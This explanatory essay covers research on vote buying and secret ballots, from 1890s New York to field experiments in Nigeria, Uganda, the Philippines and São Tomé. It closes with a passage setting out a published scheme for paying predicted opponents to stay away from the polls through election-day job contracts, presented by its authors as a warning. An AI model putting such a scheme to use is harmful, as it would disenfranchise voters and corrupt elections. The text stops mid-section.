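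Cox and Kousser tested these accounts by examining New York's turnout from 1870 to 1916 and systematically analysing election stories in newspapers of the time. The turnout figures gave each side some support, but those from around 1890, when the ballot changed, best fitted Converse and Rusk's account.

Newspaper evidence complicated Converse's account. In Guenther's summary, reports of vote buying declined with the reform, while reports of paying people to stay home increased. Parties had started to buy abstention, which they could still observe, so corruption had not simply ended. Cox and Kousser concluded that neither theory fit the detailed evidence well and proposed an explanation that combined the two.

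Newspapers may be unreliable evidence for this. *Measuring the Partisan Behavior of US Newspapers, 1880 to 1980* finds that papers were highly partisan at the start of that period, and a partisan editor had good reason to accuse the other party of bribery. DeBats cites the historian Joel Silbey, who thought such charges were almost always self-serving. In 1840 the young Abraham Lincoln dismissed the "hue and cry about frauds" in Illinois as groundless and dishonestly motivated.

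Exaggeration in the newspapers makes it harder to tell how much bribery there was than to tell whether its form changed. If editors inflated every kind of charge threefold, both before and after 1890, the proportions would still be right. The shift could mislead only if the reform changed what editors chose to print. It may have, because charges of vote buying became harder to believe once ballots were secret, and a losing party could blame bribery when its own supporters stayed home. The newspapers are therefore decent evidence that New York parties paid people to stay home, but poor evidence of how many they paid.

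DeBats is sceptical about all the evidence of bribery before the reform. Converse used investigations by reformers to suggest that 30% to 75% of votes in crowded city centres were fraudulent, most likely about 40%. Richard Bensel's history of drunkenness and intimidation at the polls relies on 48 contested congressional elections, and losers contest elections when something seems to have gone wrong. Howard Allen and Kay Allen reviewed the literature and concluded that the charges were probably grossly exaggerated. They thought bribery was most likely among the urban poor, which fits badly with Converse's emphasis on the countryside.

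DeBats closely studied Alexandria and Newport, two towns where men voted aloud, and found no allegations of bribery in newspapers or court papers after the elections he examined. He judges bribery "not proven" in both towns. Two towns can't show what happened in New York, but they are a reason not to assume that parties bought votes wherever they could see how men voted.

### Paying the lukewarm on both sides

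*Negative Vote Buying and the Secret Ballot* (Morgan and Vardy, 2012) explains this change with a model. Under an open ballot, a buyer can pay people to abstain, but this is never the best strategy. Under a secret ballot, the best strategy is to pay lukewarm supporters to vote and lukewarm opponents to stay home. In the model, secrecy also increases the amount of vote buying and may make an election cheaper to buy.

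A hypothetical town with invented prices shows how most of this works. A measure has 401 committed supporters and 600 opponents, all of whom vote, and 100 lukewarm supporters who stay home. Going to the polls costs everyone $4 in time and trouble. Voting for the side they favor is worth $1 to lukewarm supporters, $10 to lukewarm opponents and $50 to committed opponents. Each voter's chance of deciding the outcome is too small to matter. The buyer knows which group each voter belongs to.

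| Group | Number | What they do unpaid | Price of a vote for the measure | Price of staying home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed supporters | 401 | Vote for | – | – |
| Lukewarm supporters | 100 | Stay home | $3 | – |
| Lukewarm opponents | 150 | Vote against | $10 | $6 |
| Committed opponents | 450 | Vote against | $50 | $46 |

The measure is 199 votes behind, so the buyer must gain 200 net votes to pass it. The cheapest 100 come from the lukewarm supporters, at $3 each. Under an open ballot, paying a lukewarm opponent to switch costs $10 and yields two net votes, or $5 per vote, while paying her to stay home costs $6 and yields one. The buyer therefore gets the other 100 votes by paying 50 of these opponents to switch and none to stay home.

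Under a secret ballot, the buyer can't enforce a switch. Paying supporters to turn out still works, because a lukewarm supporter at the polls has no reason to vote against her own side. For the other 100 net votes, the buyer now has to keep 100 lukewarm opponents at home.

| | Open ballot | Secret ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout payments | 100 at $3 | 100 at $3 |
| Switching payments | 50 at $10 | None |
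| Abstention payments | None | 100 at $6 |
| People paid | 150 | 200 |
| Total cost | $800 | $900 |
| Result | 551 to 550 | 501 to 500 |

Lukewarm voters on both sides are the cheapest to buy because they are nearly indifferent about voting. A committed supporter needs no payment, and a committed opponent wants $46 to stay home.

#### When is an abstention never worth buying?

Under an open ballot, an abstention is the better purchase only if it costs less than half as much as a switch, and nobody in the town is that cheap to keep home. But if voting were more trouble, so that the trip cost lukewarm opponents $6, they would stay home for $4, and two abstentions would cost $8, less than the $10 for one switch. So Morgan and Vardy's claim that buyers "never" pay for abstentions under an open ballot can't hold for every electorate. Where voting was a real burden, some parties may have paid for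 abstentions long before the ballot became secret.

#### When does secrecy mean more people bought?

Morgan and Vardy measure vote buying by the share of the electorate who vote against their own preferences, and find that it is larger when ballots are secret. Nobody marks a secret ballot against her wishes for money, so the measure only makes sense if it includes people who turned out or stayed home because they were paid. In the town, secrecy raises the number of such people from 150 to 200.

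A switch changes the margin by two votes, while an abstention or an extra supporter changes it by one. The buyer therefore has to replace each switch that secrecy prevents with two abstentions, two extra supporters or one of each. If the buyer wasn't paying for switches, secrecy doesn't change the total spent. For example, with 200 lukewarm supporters available at $3 each, the buyer would spend $600 under either ballot.

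The buyer must also still want to go ahead. A buyer who values the measure at $850 will pay $800 for it but not $900, so secrecy reduces the number of people paid from 150 to zero. The cost can also rise much more steeply than in the example. With only 80 lukewarm opponents and 520 committed ones, the open-ballot price is still $800, because the buyer needs only 50 switches. Under secrecy, the buyer has to keep home all 80 lukewarm opponents and 20 committed ones at $46 each, for a total of $1,700.

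#### When is an election cheaper to buy?

It is harder to see how secrecy could lower the price, because secrecy raises it in the town. Secrecy can never save money for a lone buyer if voters behave the same way under both ballots. A buyer who can see how people vote can also see who turns up, so every payment that works under secrecy was already possible under the open ballot. Any saving has to come from a change in what other people do.

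Secrecy may change who votes. Suppose 80 of the lukewarm opponents used to vote only because their neighbours expected to see them oppose the measure, and they stay home once nobody can see their choice. The measure is then 119 votes behind. The buyer pays the 100 lukewarm supporters $3 each to vote and another 20 opponents $6 each to stay home. The total is $420, about half the open-ballot price. If secrecy discouraged the measure's supporters instead, the price would rise.

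Secrecy may also weaken a party's rival, because neither party can pay the other's supporters to switch. A party that used to spend heavily to keep its own supporters from being bought might therefore save more than it loses by being unable to buy its rival's supporters.

#### A mistake costs more than the bribe

The buyer in the town knows everyone's sympathies, which matters more under a secret ballot. A buyer who can no longer see how a paid stranger votes has to guess which side the stranger supports, and a wrong guess can lose the buyer a vote by paying a supporter to stay home or an opponent to turn out.

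If the buyer correctly identifies opponents 80% of the time, paying 100 people to abstain removes 80 votes against the buyer's side and 20 votes for it, a net gain of 60. The price of a net vote rises from $6 to $10. At 60% accuracy it is $30, and at 50% the buyer gains no net votes. The buyer will also pay some people who would not have voted anyway.

In his summary of the New York reports, Guenther describes the people whom parties paid to stay home as "politically unaligned". This is puzzling, because if these people were equally likely to vote either way, their absence would gain the buyer nothing on average. The payments make more sense if party workers thought these voters leaned towards the other side, or expected the other side to win them over. In the first years after 1890, a local party worker who had watched the same men carry tickets to the polls for a decade could probably have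 made a good guess about how they would vote.

### Secrecy that hides everything but the result

Morgan and Vardy's conclusions depend on the buyer being able to see who votes. Their earlier paper, *On the Buyability of Voting Bodies* (Vardy and Morgan, 2007), models stricter secrecy. Interest groups can make payments that depend only on the outcome, not on what individual voters do, so they can't pay for abstentions. The journal version (Morgan and Várdy, 2011) concludes that secrecy is an effective defence when buyers compete, but much less so when there is only one.

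In other models too, secrecy can hurt competing buyers more than a lone buyer. In Dekel and colleagues' model, rivals whose payments can depend only on the outcome may have to spend far more than rivals who can pay cash for votes. Dal Bó's developer, who has no rival, pays about the same under a secret or an open ballot unless he can make offers that depend on whether a vote is decisive.

The more realistic version of secrecy depends on the setting. Everyone usually attends a small committee, so payments for abstention are hard to hide and the stricter model fits better. In a general election, thousands of people stay home for their own reasons, and a few hundred more would attract little notice.

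### Did turnout fall because bribery stopped?

Economists have tried to measure past vote buying by how much turnout fell when the ballot became secret. Heckelman (1995), in *The Effect of the Secret Ballot on Voter Turnout Rates*, argues that bribes had made voting worth the trouble for many people, who rationally stopped voting when the bribes stopped. He compares elections for governor across states, controls for other changes in election law, and attributes a 7 percentage point fall in turnout to the secret ballot.

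The invented town shows why we can't infer from such a figure whether bribery stopped. When the buyer uses the open ballot, all 1,101 people vote. If the buyer gives up under the secret ballot, the 100 lukewarm supporters stay home and turnout falls to 1,001. If the buyer adapts instead, those supporters still vote but 100 opponents stay home, so turnout is again 1,001. The same fall of about nine percentage points is consistent with both the end of vote buying and an increase of a third in the number of people paid. Cox and Kousser's newspaper reports are valuable because they can help show which of these happened, while turnout figures alone cannot.

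*From Open to Secret Ballot* (Aidt and Jensen, 2012) turns Heckelman's idea into a model. People vote if the satisfaction of voting plus the bribe they expect is at least as great as the trouble of voting. Suppose satisfaction is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the trouble is 0.3. Without bribes, 70% vote. If parties offer one voter in four a bribe worth 0.4, the average voter expects 0.1 and turnout rises to 80%. When secrecy ends the bribes, turnout falls by ten points, and the size of the fall indicates how much vote buying there was.

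They reason that bribery should already have been declining in richer, more urban and better-educated places, where votes cost more and landlords or employers had less control over voters. Turnout should therefore have fallen less there after the reform. They find evidence of this in the American states between 1870 and 1950, and in British constituencies at the elections just before and after the Ballot Act of 1872.

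The pattern supports the bribery explanation, but illiteracy could produce it too. Poorer places had more people who couldn't read, and they would have found it harder to mark an official ballot alone than to cast a ticket from a party worker. The model also assumes that secrecy ends vote buying completely, which Aidt and Jensen call an extreme assumption made for simplicity. It leaves out payments to abstain, which could push turnout below the 70% who would vote unpaid. Nobody knows what share of New York's voters would have voted unpaid.

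#### Two kinds of secret ballot

The strongest challenge to Heckelman comes from the design of the new secret ballots. Some states grouped the candidates by office, so a voter had to find his choice for each office separately. Others printed each party's candidates in a single column, much like the old tickets.

*Reevaluating the Vote Market Hypothesis* (2015) compares two ballot designs in elections for governor from 1870 to 1910. Turnout fell significantly in states whose ballots grouped candidates by office, but the party-column ballot did not lead to a decline. If the loss of bribes had been the main cause, turnout should have fallen under both designs.

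This is also some evidence against the view that parties across the country paid huge numbers of people to stay home, since such payments should have reduced turnout whatever the ballot layout. It doesn't rule out such payments in New York, where a few thousand could decide a close election without much effect on a national comparison. States also chose their own ballot designs, and those that chose the party column may have had stronger parties that were better at getting people to vote.

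#### Neighbours instead of buyers

Guenther proposes a cause that doesn't involve money. Under the ticket system, friends and neighbours could see how a man voted as easily as party workers could, so many people may have voted to fit in. He examined state legislative districts in eighteen states and found that turnout dropped sharply after the reform even where parties had no incentive to buy votes. Part of Heckelman's seven points may therefore be due to lost social pressure. But neighbours could still see who stayed home, so Guenther's explanation works best for people who wanted to be seen supporting the right party, not just voting.

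Modern evidence on this is mixed. Guenther cites one field experiment in which threatening to tell people's neighbours whether they had voted raised turnout considerably, and another in which reminding people that their ballots were secret also raised it. Evidently some people vote because they are being watched, while others prefer to vote unobserved.

#### Who wanted the reform, and when

States did not adopt the secret ballot at random, which makes before-and-after comparisons harder to interpret. Aidt and Jensen find that income, urbanisation and education help predict when American states, Western European countries and Latin American countries adopted it. They take this as a sign that politicians gave up the open ballot once buying votes was no longer worthwhile. If so, much of the vote buying had already stopped by the time of the reform, and the drop in turnout understates how extensive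 it had once been.

Leading parties may also have had a selfish motive. *Secret Ballot Protects Incumbency Advantage* argues that bribery favoured challengers when candidates didn't know how individuals would vote. If one party has 60% support, the other has 40%, and both pay $10 to voters picked at random, the smaller party reaches an opponent six times out of ten and pays about $16.67 for each vote it wins over. The larger party pays $25, because only four in ten of its payments reach opponents and the rest go to people who would have supported it anyway. A ban on all vote buying therefore suits the larger party. Turnout might fall in the years afterwards simply because the leading party had become harder to beat.

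Sunday Magazine's *Big Decline in Total Vote in New York State* summarises a newspaper article, written after the 1912 election, that gave two reasons for the falling vote. One was a 1908 law that made city voters sign their names in a poll book or admit that they could not. The other was a shortage of campaign money, with party workers in rural districts complaining that they no longer had enough to "get out the vote". Neither reason can explain what happened around 1890, but both could have lowered turnout in the last part of Cox and Kousser's series. The complaint about money is ambiguous, since getting out the vote might have meant hiring wagons or paying lukewarm supporters to vote.

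## Cash offers under a secret ballot today: what field experiments show

In Morgan and Vardy's model, buyers stop paying people to switch their votes once the ballot is secret, because sellers can take the money and vote as they like. Yet parties in many countries still hand out cash and ask for votes in return, so either they are wasting the money or something makes recipients vote as asked.

*Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy?* (Ascencio and Chang 2024) reviews the explanations political scientists have offered. The table lists the main ones and what we should see if each is right.

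| Why the payment might work | What we should then see |
|---|---|
| The voter doubts that her ballot is secret | People comply when they think someone could be watching, even if nobody is |
| The voter feels she owes something for the gift | Buyers look for people who return favours, and telling voters they owe nothing weakens the payments |
| The buyer's local agent, or *broker*, can check after all | Brokers look at ballots, enter the booth or compare results across polling stations |
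| The money goes to supporters who might not have voted | Payments raise turnout, and nobody needs to see a ballot |

Some researchers add that a gift can advertise a candidate by showing that they have money and a chance of winning. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they are not equally useful to a buyer who wants to overturn a majority. That buyer needs opponents to switch or stay home, and usually can't win just by paying the few supporters who don't vote to turn out.

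### Checking the ballot anyway

Some buyers break the secrecy of the ballot. When the Nigerian state of Ekiti elected a governor on 20 June 2026, party agents asked voters to show their marked ballots as proof, Ogunrinde (2026) reported in *#EkitiDecides2026*. Monitors from the Centre for Journalism Innovation and Development watched agents buying votes. According to allAfrica's *#ekitidecides2026* (2026), the agents offered up to 15,000 naira per vote in one district and up to 10,000 in another. Elsewhere they gave voters numbered vouchers to exchange for money later, away from the polling station.

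Vouchers presumably suit the buyer because the agent can withhold payment until he has seen the ballot, and no cash changes hands where police might be watching.

The monitors also saw agents offering to help people vote. Nigerian law allows this only for voters with a disability or similar difficulty, who must choose the helper themselves. The same trick is common in Uganda. Blattman, Larreguy and colleagues (2024) interviewed 438 brokers there for *Eat Widely, Vote Wisely*, and 28% said they had cast ballots for people who had accepted gifts. The voters pretended to be illiterate so that the broker could enter the booth with them.

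Vicente and Wantchekon (2009), in *Clientelism and vote buying*, mention two other methods from São Tomé and Príncipe, an island country off West Africa. Some people photographed their completed ballots. Others cast a ballot the buyer had already filled in and brought back their own unused ballot as proof.

A broker can also use the official count to detect that some of the people he paid didn't comply. If he pays 80 people at a polling station and his candidate gets 50 votes there, at least 30 of them didn't comply. He can't tell which ones, but he can stop paying that village at the next election. In Uganda, the managers who supervise brokers similarly use local results to judge whether a broker has done the job.

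The reports from Ekiti give the highest offers, not the average, and they don't show how many people accepted or would have voted the same way without the money. Ugwu (2026) reports in *Ekiti Decides* that Samson Itodo, who runs the civic group Yiaga Africa, called the level of vote buying "really troubling" but said it was too early to know whether the parties had bought the high turnout.

Nigeria's Electoral Act of 2026 punishes vote trading with a fine of at least 5 million naira, up to two years in prison, or both. The fine alone is more than 300 times the highest reported offer, so a seller with even a 1 in 300 chance of paying it would lose money on average. Police warned on election day that they would punish buyers and sellers (Ede 2026, *#EkitiDecides2026*), and about ten anti-corruption officers went to the governor's own polling station. These election-day reports don't cover convictions,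 so they don't show how likely sellers were to be fined.

### Does an offer make people doubt that the ballot is secret?

A buyer who can't see ballots may still benefit if voters think he can. Ascencio and Chang argue that the offer itself can create this belief, because a voter may reason that nobody would pay her without a way to check.

In a 2012 Mexican survey, about 74% of people who had received no offer agreed completely that their vote was always secret, compared with 64% of those who had received one. Offers may have made people doubt the secrecy of the ballot, or parties may have chosen to approach people who already doubted it.

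To rule this out, Ascencio and Chang asked 1,043 Mexicans to imagine an election in which they supported one of the two leading candidates. They told some participants that a broker for the rival had offered them goods, and told the others that he had not. Everyone then rated how likely it was that the broker could find out how they voted, from 0 (not likely at all) to 3 (very likely).

The average was 1.04 without an offer and 1.22 with one, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The share who thought the broker had no real chance of finding out fell from 40.5% to 34%. The effect is modest, and the participants were only imagining a bribe. Perhaps more strikingly, almost 60% of people doubted the secrecy of the ballot even without an offer.

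#### Bribes in the laboratory

Ascencio and Chang then tested whether such doubts change votes, using 70 students at New York University's campus in Abu Dhabi. In each round, one student played a candidate and another played a voter who preferred the other side. Forty percent of the time, the computer gave the candidate the power to see and punish the voter's choice, and only the candidate knew whether he had it. The candidate could then offer the voter 40 tokens.

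The voter received 120 tokens if the candidate lost. Voting against him instead of for him raised his chance of losing from 40% to 60%, which was worth 24 tokens to her on average. But if she took the bribe and didn't vote for him, she lost 40 tokens whenever he could see her vote. So she did better by voting for him only if she thought there was more than a 60% chance that he could see it. If she learned nothing from the offer, she would put that chance at 40% and vote against him.

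In practice, an offer was evidence that the candidate could see the vote. Candidates who could see it made an offer about 64% of the time, and those who couldn't did so about 18% of the time. About 70% of offers therefore came from candidates with the power to punish, which was enough to make compliance worthwhile. Receiving an offer raised a voter's estimated chance of voting for the candidate from 6% to 63%.

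After the game, 83% of the students who gave their beliefs thought that a candidate who made an offer could see the vote, while only 10% thought so of a candidate who made none. An offer raised the chance of compliance by 78 percentage points among students whose beliefs depended completely on the offer, and by 51 points among those whose beliefs did not depend on it at all. Doubt about secrecy created by the offer therefore explains some of the compliance, but less than other causes such as gratitude or a general belief that the candidate was always watching.

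The game also gave candidates unusually little reason to bluff. A bribe cost the candidate 40 tokens, and winning over an opponent was worth 40 tokens to him on average, so a candidate who couldn't see the vote gained nothing by pretending he could. If real bribes cost less than the votes are worth, candidates who can't check votes have a good reason to offer bribes too. Voters who understood this would learn less from an offer, and the effect would weaken.

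### Promising not to sell

If people comply because they feel they owe the buyer something, a promise made beforehand might help them resist. *Temptation in Vote-Selling* (Hicken, Leider and colleagues, 2014) tested this in Sorsogon City, Philippines, before the May 2013 local elections.

Campaigns there went from house to house in the last week, often with a packet for each voter by name. They typically paid 250 to 500 pesos (about $6 to $12) for a vote in the mayor and vice-mayor races, but only 20 to 100 pesos (about $0.50 to $2.40) in the city council race. They usually attached the money to a sample ballot that the voter could take to the polls.

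The researchers randomly divided 883 registered voters into three groups:

- One group received an invitation to promise not to take money from any candidate.
- Another received an invitation to promise to vote according to conscience even if they took money.
- The third group made no promise.

All three groups watched a three-minute video against vote selling, so any difference between them should come from the promises rather than the video.

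People seldom admit to selling a vote, so Hicken and colleagues measured vote switching instead. Participants rated the candidates before the election and reported their vote afterwards. Anyone who voted for a candidate other than their favourite counted as a switcher. People switch for many reasons, but those reasons should be equally common in all three groups.

In the council race, 47.1% of the group without a promise switched. Inviting voters to promise not to take money reduced this share by 10.9 percentage points. In the races for mayor and vice-mayor, where the payments were larger, the effect was close to zero and not statistically significant. The promise to take the money but vote according to conscience was significantly less effective.

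With fewer than 300 people in each group, a simple comparison of two such percentages has a margin of error of about eight points. The promise probably reduced switching in the council race, but the true effect could be anywhere from a few points to almost twenty.

Participants might also have lied to appear consistent. Hicken and colleagues argue that participants would then have lied at least as much about the more important races, where there was no effect. This is a reasonable argument, though the races differed in other ways. For example, voters could choose up to four council members but only one mayor, which may have made their council votes harder to remember.

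#### How a promise can backfire

The advice to take the money and vote your conscience sounds better for the voter, who keeps both the money and her vote. Hicken and colleagues suggest it worked poorly because people underestimate how much a gift will influence them. They give an example of how this could even make the promise harmful.

Suppose a voter prefers her favourite candidate by 9 points, where points measure both money and satisfaction. The rival offers her 8 points of money and her favourite offers 4. If she accepts the rival's gift, she will feel drawn to the rival at the polls by 12 points for each point of difference between the gifts, or 48 in total. Beforehand, she expects a pull of only 2.5 points for each point of difference, or 10 in total. That is still more than 9, so she foresees that the gift would make her switch. She refuses it because the 8 points of money are worth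 less to her than the 9 she would lose by switching.

Now someone asks her to promise to vote her conscience. She gains 7 points if she keeps the promise and loses 7 if she breaks it, so her reason to stay loyal grows by 14 points, to 23. She expects a pull of only 10, so she thinks the money is safe to take and accepts it. At the polls the pull is 48, and she switches. Without the promise, she would have refused the money and voted for her favourite.

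In a race with smaller gifts, say 4 from the rival and 2 from her favourite, she expects a pull of 5 and takes the money anyway. The actual pull is 24, so she switches. A promise to refuse all money would prevent this, because keeping the promise is worth 7, more than the 6 points of gifts she gives up. A promise to vote her conscience would narrowly fail, because 24 is more than 23.

In this model, the conscience promise should work better than the refusal promise both for people who know exactly how a gift will affect them and for people who expect it to have no effect. It can do worse only for people who expect some effect but underestimate it, which is why Hicken and colleagues conclude that voters partly understand their own weakness.

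### A campaign that increased vote buying

The Philippine experiment involved too few people for candidates to notice. Candidates in Uganda did notice a much larger campaign, which a coalition of civic groups ran in the three weeks before the general election of February 2016.

Activists delivered leaflets, held three meetings in each village and encouraged residents to pass a resolution against vote buying. They put up posters in villages that passed one, and automated phone calls repeated the message the day before the election. Blattman and colleagues worked with the coalition to choose at random where to campaign among 918 parishes, each containing several villages. A third of the parishes received no campaign. In another third, the campaign covered about half of the polling stations where the coalition had local activists, and in the rest it covered all of them. The researchers then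 surveyed 28,454 registered voters and collected the official results.

The campaign told people to refuse the money, but many villages preferred to follow a Ugandan saying, "eat widely, vote wisely", which means taking everyone's gifts and voting for whomever you like. About two thirds of the village resolutions adopted this approach, and only a third committed the village to ending vote selling.

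The table shows how the campaign changed vote buying and support for incumbents. The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the outcome normally varies, with standard errors in brackets. An effect about twice its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Outcome | Effect in villages with the campaign | Effect of covering a whole parish |
|---|---|---|
| Vote buying by incumbents | 0.01 (0.03) | 0.01 (0.05) |
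| Vote buying by challengers | 0.06 (0.02) | 0.09 (0.05) |
| Support for incumbents, survey | −0.06 (0.03) | −0.18 (0.06) |
| Support for incumbents, official results | −0.07 (0.05) | −0.17 (0.10) |

Incumbents bought about as many votes as before, while challengers bought more. People in villages with the campaign were about 10% more likely to receive a gift from a challenger, and the average value of challengers' gifts rose by about 20%. In a fully covered parish, the president lost about 3.2 percentage points and incumbent members of parliament about 4.2. The survey provides fairly strong evidence of this loss. The official results suggest a loss of about the same size, but they are less precise and their margin of error includes zero.

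#### Why the challengers gained

Before the campaign, incumbents did most of the buying. In parishes without the campaign, 28% of people said they had received cash from an incumbent and 15% from a challenger, and the average amount from incumbents was three times that from challengers. A campaign that made voters feel less obliged to those who paid them would therefore hurt incumbents most. The campaign also taught people to connect vote buying with poor schools and clinics, for which they were likely to blame the politicians in office.

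Both changes were small. The share of people who took cash from one candidate and voted for another rose from 12% to about 13.3%, and the share who felt close to the incumbents' parties fell from 35% to about 30%. Blattman and colleagues calculate that these changes are too small to explain all of the lost votes, so they look for the rest of the explanation in the challengers' behaviour.

Challengers may buy more votes when voters feel less bound by gifts, because an incumbent's earlier gift no longer secures a village and a challenger has a better chance of winning votes there. The challenger's own gifts are also worth less, so the net effect depends on how far ahead the incumbent was. In Uganda, the better chance seems to have outweighed the lower value of the gifts. Challengers' brokers told the researchers that they saw an opportunity and moved into villages that incumbents had dominated.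 They also campaigned more on policy in the fully covered parishes.

Incumbents could have responded by paying more or moving their money elsewhere. Their brokers must often have known about the campaign, because brokers, candidates or other influential people attended 70% of the village meetings and argued for vote buying at about three quarters of those. But the brokers had little reason to report the problem, since a broker who told the candidate that gifts no longer worked in his village might have lost the money he was handing out. Incumbents' organisations were also larger and probably slower to change plans.

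Blattman and colleagues suggest running such campaigns earlier, before incumbents have settled their plans, so that incumbents also cut back on buying votes. This is plausible but untested. The researchers built their model after seeing results that contradicted some of their expectations, and the brokers they interviewed were not a representative sample.

The campaign may still have helped local schools. In the following school year, test scores rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in schools near the polling stations it covered, perhaps because local officials worked harder once they faced stronger competition. The incumbents' losses didn't last, and by the 2021 election the president did as well in those places as elsewhere.

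### Why a similar campaign helped the incumbent in São Tomé

Vicente (2007) studied an earlier campaign with the opposite result. Before São Tomé and Príncipe's presidential election of July 2006, the electoral commission sponsored the door-to-door delivery of 10,000 leaflets to tell people that vote buying was illegal and urge them to vote in good conscience. The campaign covered 40 areas chosen at random from a representative group of 50, and Vicente interviewed 1,034 people across all 50 before and after the election. Vote buying was common, and 64% of people in one of his polls said they had seen it in their area, according to Green in *Brief 20*.

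The campaign reduced turnout by 3 to 6 percentage points. The incumbent's vote rose and the challenger's fell, each by nearly 4%. Vicente reports in IGC's *Is vote-buying always bad for development?* that vote buying became less frequent and cheaper, and that people said money had less influence on how they voted.

The fall in turnout suggests that some of the money had been bringing people to the polls, but only if the leaflets lowered turnout by reducing vote buying or its influence. They might also have discouraged people from voting by reminding them that politics was corrupt. Only ten of the surveyed areas received no leaflets, so a few unusual places could have strongly affected the comparison, although Vicente and Wantchekon report that the official results agree with the survey.

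They think the campaign hurt the challenger because he relied more on cash. The incumbent could offer other things, such as government jobs after the election. They support this with an experiment in Benin in 2001, in which presidential candidates agreed to promise only local or personal favours in some villages and only national policies in others. Promises of favours worked better for incumbents than for challengers.

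Vicente and Wantchekon add that promises of jobs are easier to enforce than cash payments, because a voter gets the job only if the candidate wins and so has an incentive to vote for him even under a secret ballot. But this incentive is tiny for any one voter, by Dekel and colleagues' arithmetic, because a single vote is very unlikely to decide the election.

Both campaigns therefore fit a pattern in which persuading people that a gift creates no debt hurts whichever side depends more on gifts. The candidates' reactions may explain why vote buying fell in São Tomé and not in Uganda. The São Tomé campaign took most politicians by surprise, whereas the Ugandan one was large and public enough for challengers to exploit.

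### How many of the paid voters were opponents?

The field evidence on payments to opponents is thin.

In Sorsogon City, campaigns paid likely supporters first and undecided voters next, and spent little on people who seemed to favour a rival. Hicken and colleagues measured switching, but many of the switchers may have only slightly preferred their favourite, and a campaign could easily have mistaken them for supporters or undecided voters.

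The Ugandan study doesn't separate payments to supporters from payments to opponents. Brokers looked for people who would return a favour, and 73% of the brokers interviewed were confident that people who took gifts voted as agreed. Voters' answers suggest this was too optimistic. In parishes without the campaign, 12% of people said they had taken cash from a candidate and voted for someone else. Since 28% to 43% had taken cash, at least a quarter of those who took it had voted against someone who paid them. Many of the others would probably have supported the payer anyway, because about 65% of those surveyed felt close to the president's party.

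Ascencio and Chang's experiments come closest to testing payments to opponents, because their voters always preferred the side opposing the buyer. But one group only imagined the offer, and the other played for tokens. In Ekiti, monitors recorded payments to vote for a party but could not tell whom the voters would otherwise have chosen.

There is even less evidence of payments to abstain. Vicente and Wantchekon mention reports from São Tomé that buyers paid known opponents for their identity cards before election day so they couldn't vote. This method is effective because the buyer doesn't have to check whether the seller stays home. But Vicente judged the practice, along with the photographed and swapped ballots, too rare to matter statistically.

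Abstention payments could be more common than this suggests, because they are hard to detect. Monitors stand at polling stations, so they don't see people who were paid to stay away. The surveys in Uganda asked about gifts in exchange for votes, and people paid to stay home might not have thought the question applied to them.

### Did any of this change who won?

None of the three field experiments shows that vote buying reversed an election result. In Sorsogon City, a city with 84,284 registered voters, a 10.9-point reduction in a group of about 300 means roughly 32 people voted differently.

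In Uganda, President Yoweri Museveni won by 60.8% to 35.4%. The places studied, including those without the campaign, contained about 6% of the country's polling stations. Even if the campaign had lowered his vote share by 3.2 points in all of them, his national share would have fallen by only about 0.2 points. Parliamentary races had smaller electorates and were sometimes closer, but Blattman and colleagues think the campaign is unlikely to have changed who won those either.

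These experiments also test campaigns that oppose vote buying, so they can't show who would have won if nobody had bought any votes. A researcher would need to know how many votes the money changed for each side, take the difference because purchases by rival parties partly cancel out, and compare it with the winner's margin. Kenneth Greene's finding of no detectable influence on average suggests that reversals are uncommon, but it doesn't rule them out. A few hundred bought votes could decide one close race and easily go unnoticed in an average over many elections.

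## A job that keeps opponents from the polls: a scheme to test US law

Payments to stay home leave so few traces that nobody knows how common they are. In 2021, Sønderholm and colleagues asked whether a buyer in the United States could make them openly, as wages for a real job. They concluded that this could be done without breaking federal law. They published the scheme as a warning, without endorsing it, and proposed three ways to stop it.

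The buyer hires a data company to predict how each person in a district will vote, then sends likely opponents an employment contract. Anyone who signs must pick up litter in public places outside her home county on election day, from the time her polling station opens until it closes. The contract doesn't mention voting. She gets her money as soon as she signs. After the election, the buyer looks up who voted and can sue anyone who took the money and voted anyway.

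The buyer uses the prediction to choose whom to pay, and the job's hours and distance from the polls keep those people from voting. Public records show who didn't vote, and the contract lets the buyer threaten legal action, which New York's party workers couldn't do in the 1890s. The type of work hardly matters. Signers could also stay home all day phoning people for donations to a children's cancer charity.

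People have bought or encouraged abstentions in simpler ways. Between 1962 and 1984, Australia required most citizens to vote but exempted Aboriginal people, and others often used alcohol to lure them away from the polls. In 2016, Donald Trump's campaign used personal data to find likely Clinton voters and encourage them, without payment, to stay home. Sønderholm and colleagues think their scheme would work better because it offers money and the buyer can check the result.

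### Can the buyer find the right people?

Every US state keeps a list of which elections each registered voter voted in, but states differ on who may buy it. Michigan sells its list to anyone for non-commercial purposes. Using the list to enforce employment contracts might break that condition. New Hampshire sells to candidates and political committees but not to researchers. Sønderholm and colleagues put the price of all the available lists at about $137,000 for a political party.

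The buyer then has to predict which side each person supports. Nickerson and Rogers's *Political Campaigns and Big Data* describes how campaigns once relied mainly on a person's party affiliation and how their precinct had voted. By 2021, twelve facts, such as age, race and religious observance, could predict a person's choice with more than 90% accuracy in some demographic groups. The two main parties each held over 900 pieces of data on every voter.

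The buyer also needs to know who will vote. Data companies sell this as a separate score between 0 and 1, according to Harvard's *The Business of Predicting and Winning Elections*. Voting records also help. If a 60-year-old looks like a committed opponent but has never voted, the buyer can ignore her.

The 90% figure applies only to some groups, probably those with many committed partisans. Lukewarm opponents, who are cheaper to keep at home, are harder to tell from lukewarm supporters. Predictions are also probably less accurate in countries with many parties.

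### How 401 early votes defeat the scheme

The contract covers only election day, so it has no effect on anyone who has already voted. Sønderholm and colleagues give an example with 600 opponents and 400 supporters, all of whom intend to vote. The buyer needs 201 opponents to stay home. If 401 opponents vote early, only 199 are left, and the buyer loses by 401 to 400 even if all 199 sign.

Slightly more than 40% of American voters voted early in 2016, and the share was rising. If 40% of the opponents here voted early, the buyer would have to persuade 201 of the remaining 360, or 56%, to spend a day picking up litter in another county, which is a very high acceptance rate for such a job.

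The buyer waits until early voting ends to make the offer, so that nobody can see it and then vote early. In Texas in 2020, early voting ended on the Friday before the election, so a buyer there would have had only three full days to recruit everyone.

### What an absent opponent costs

Florida in 2000 shows how cheap the scheme can be, because 538 abstentions among George W. Bush's voters would have overturned his 537-vote lead. If the job paid $200, including travel, and every signer would otherwise have voted for Bush, changing the state's result would have cost $107,600. The table shows how the cost rises when some of the money goes to signers who would not have voted for Bush.

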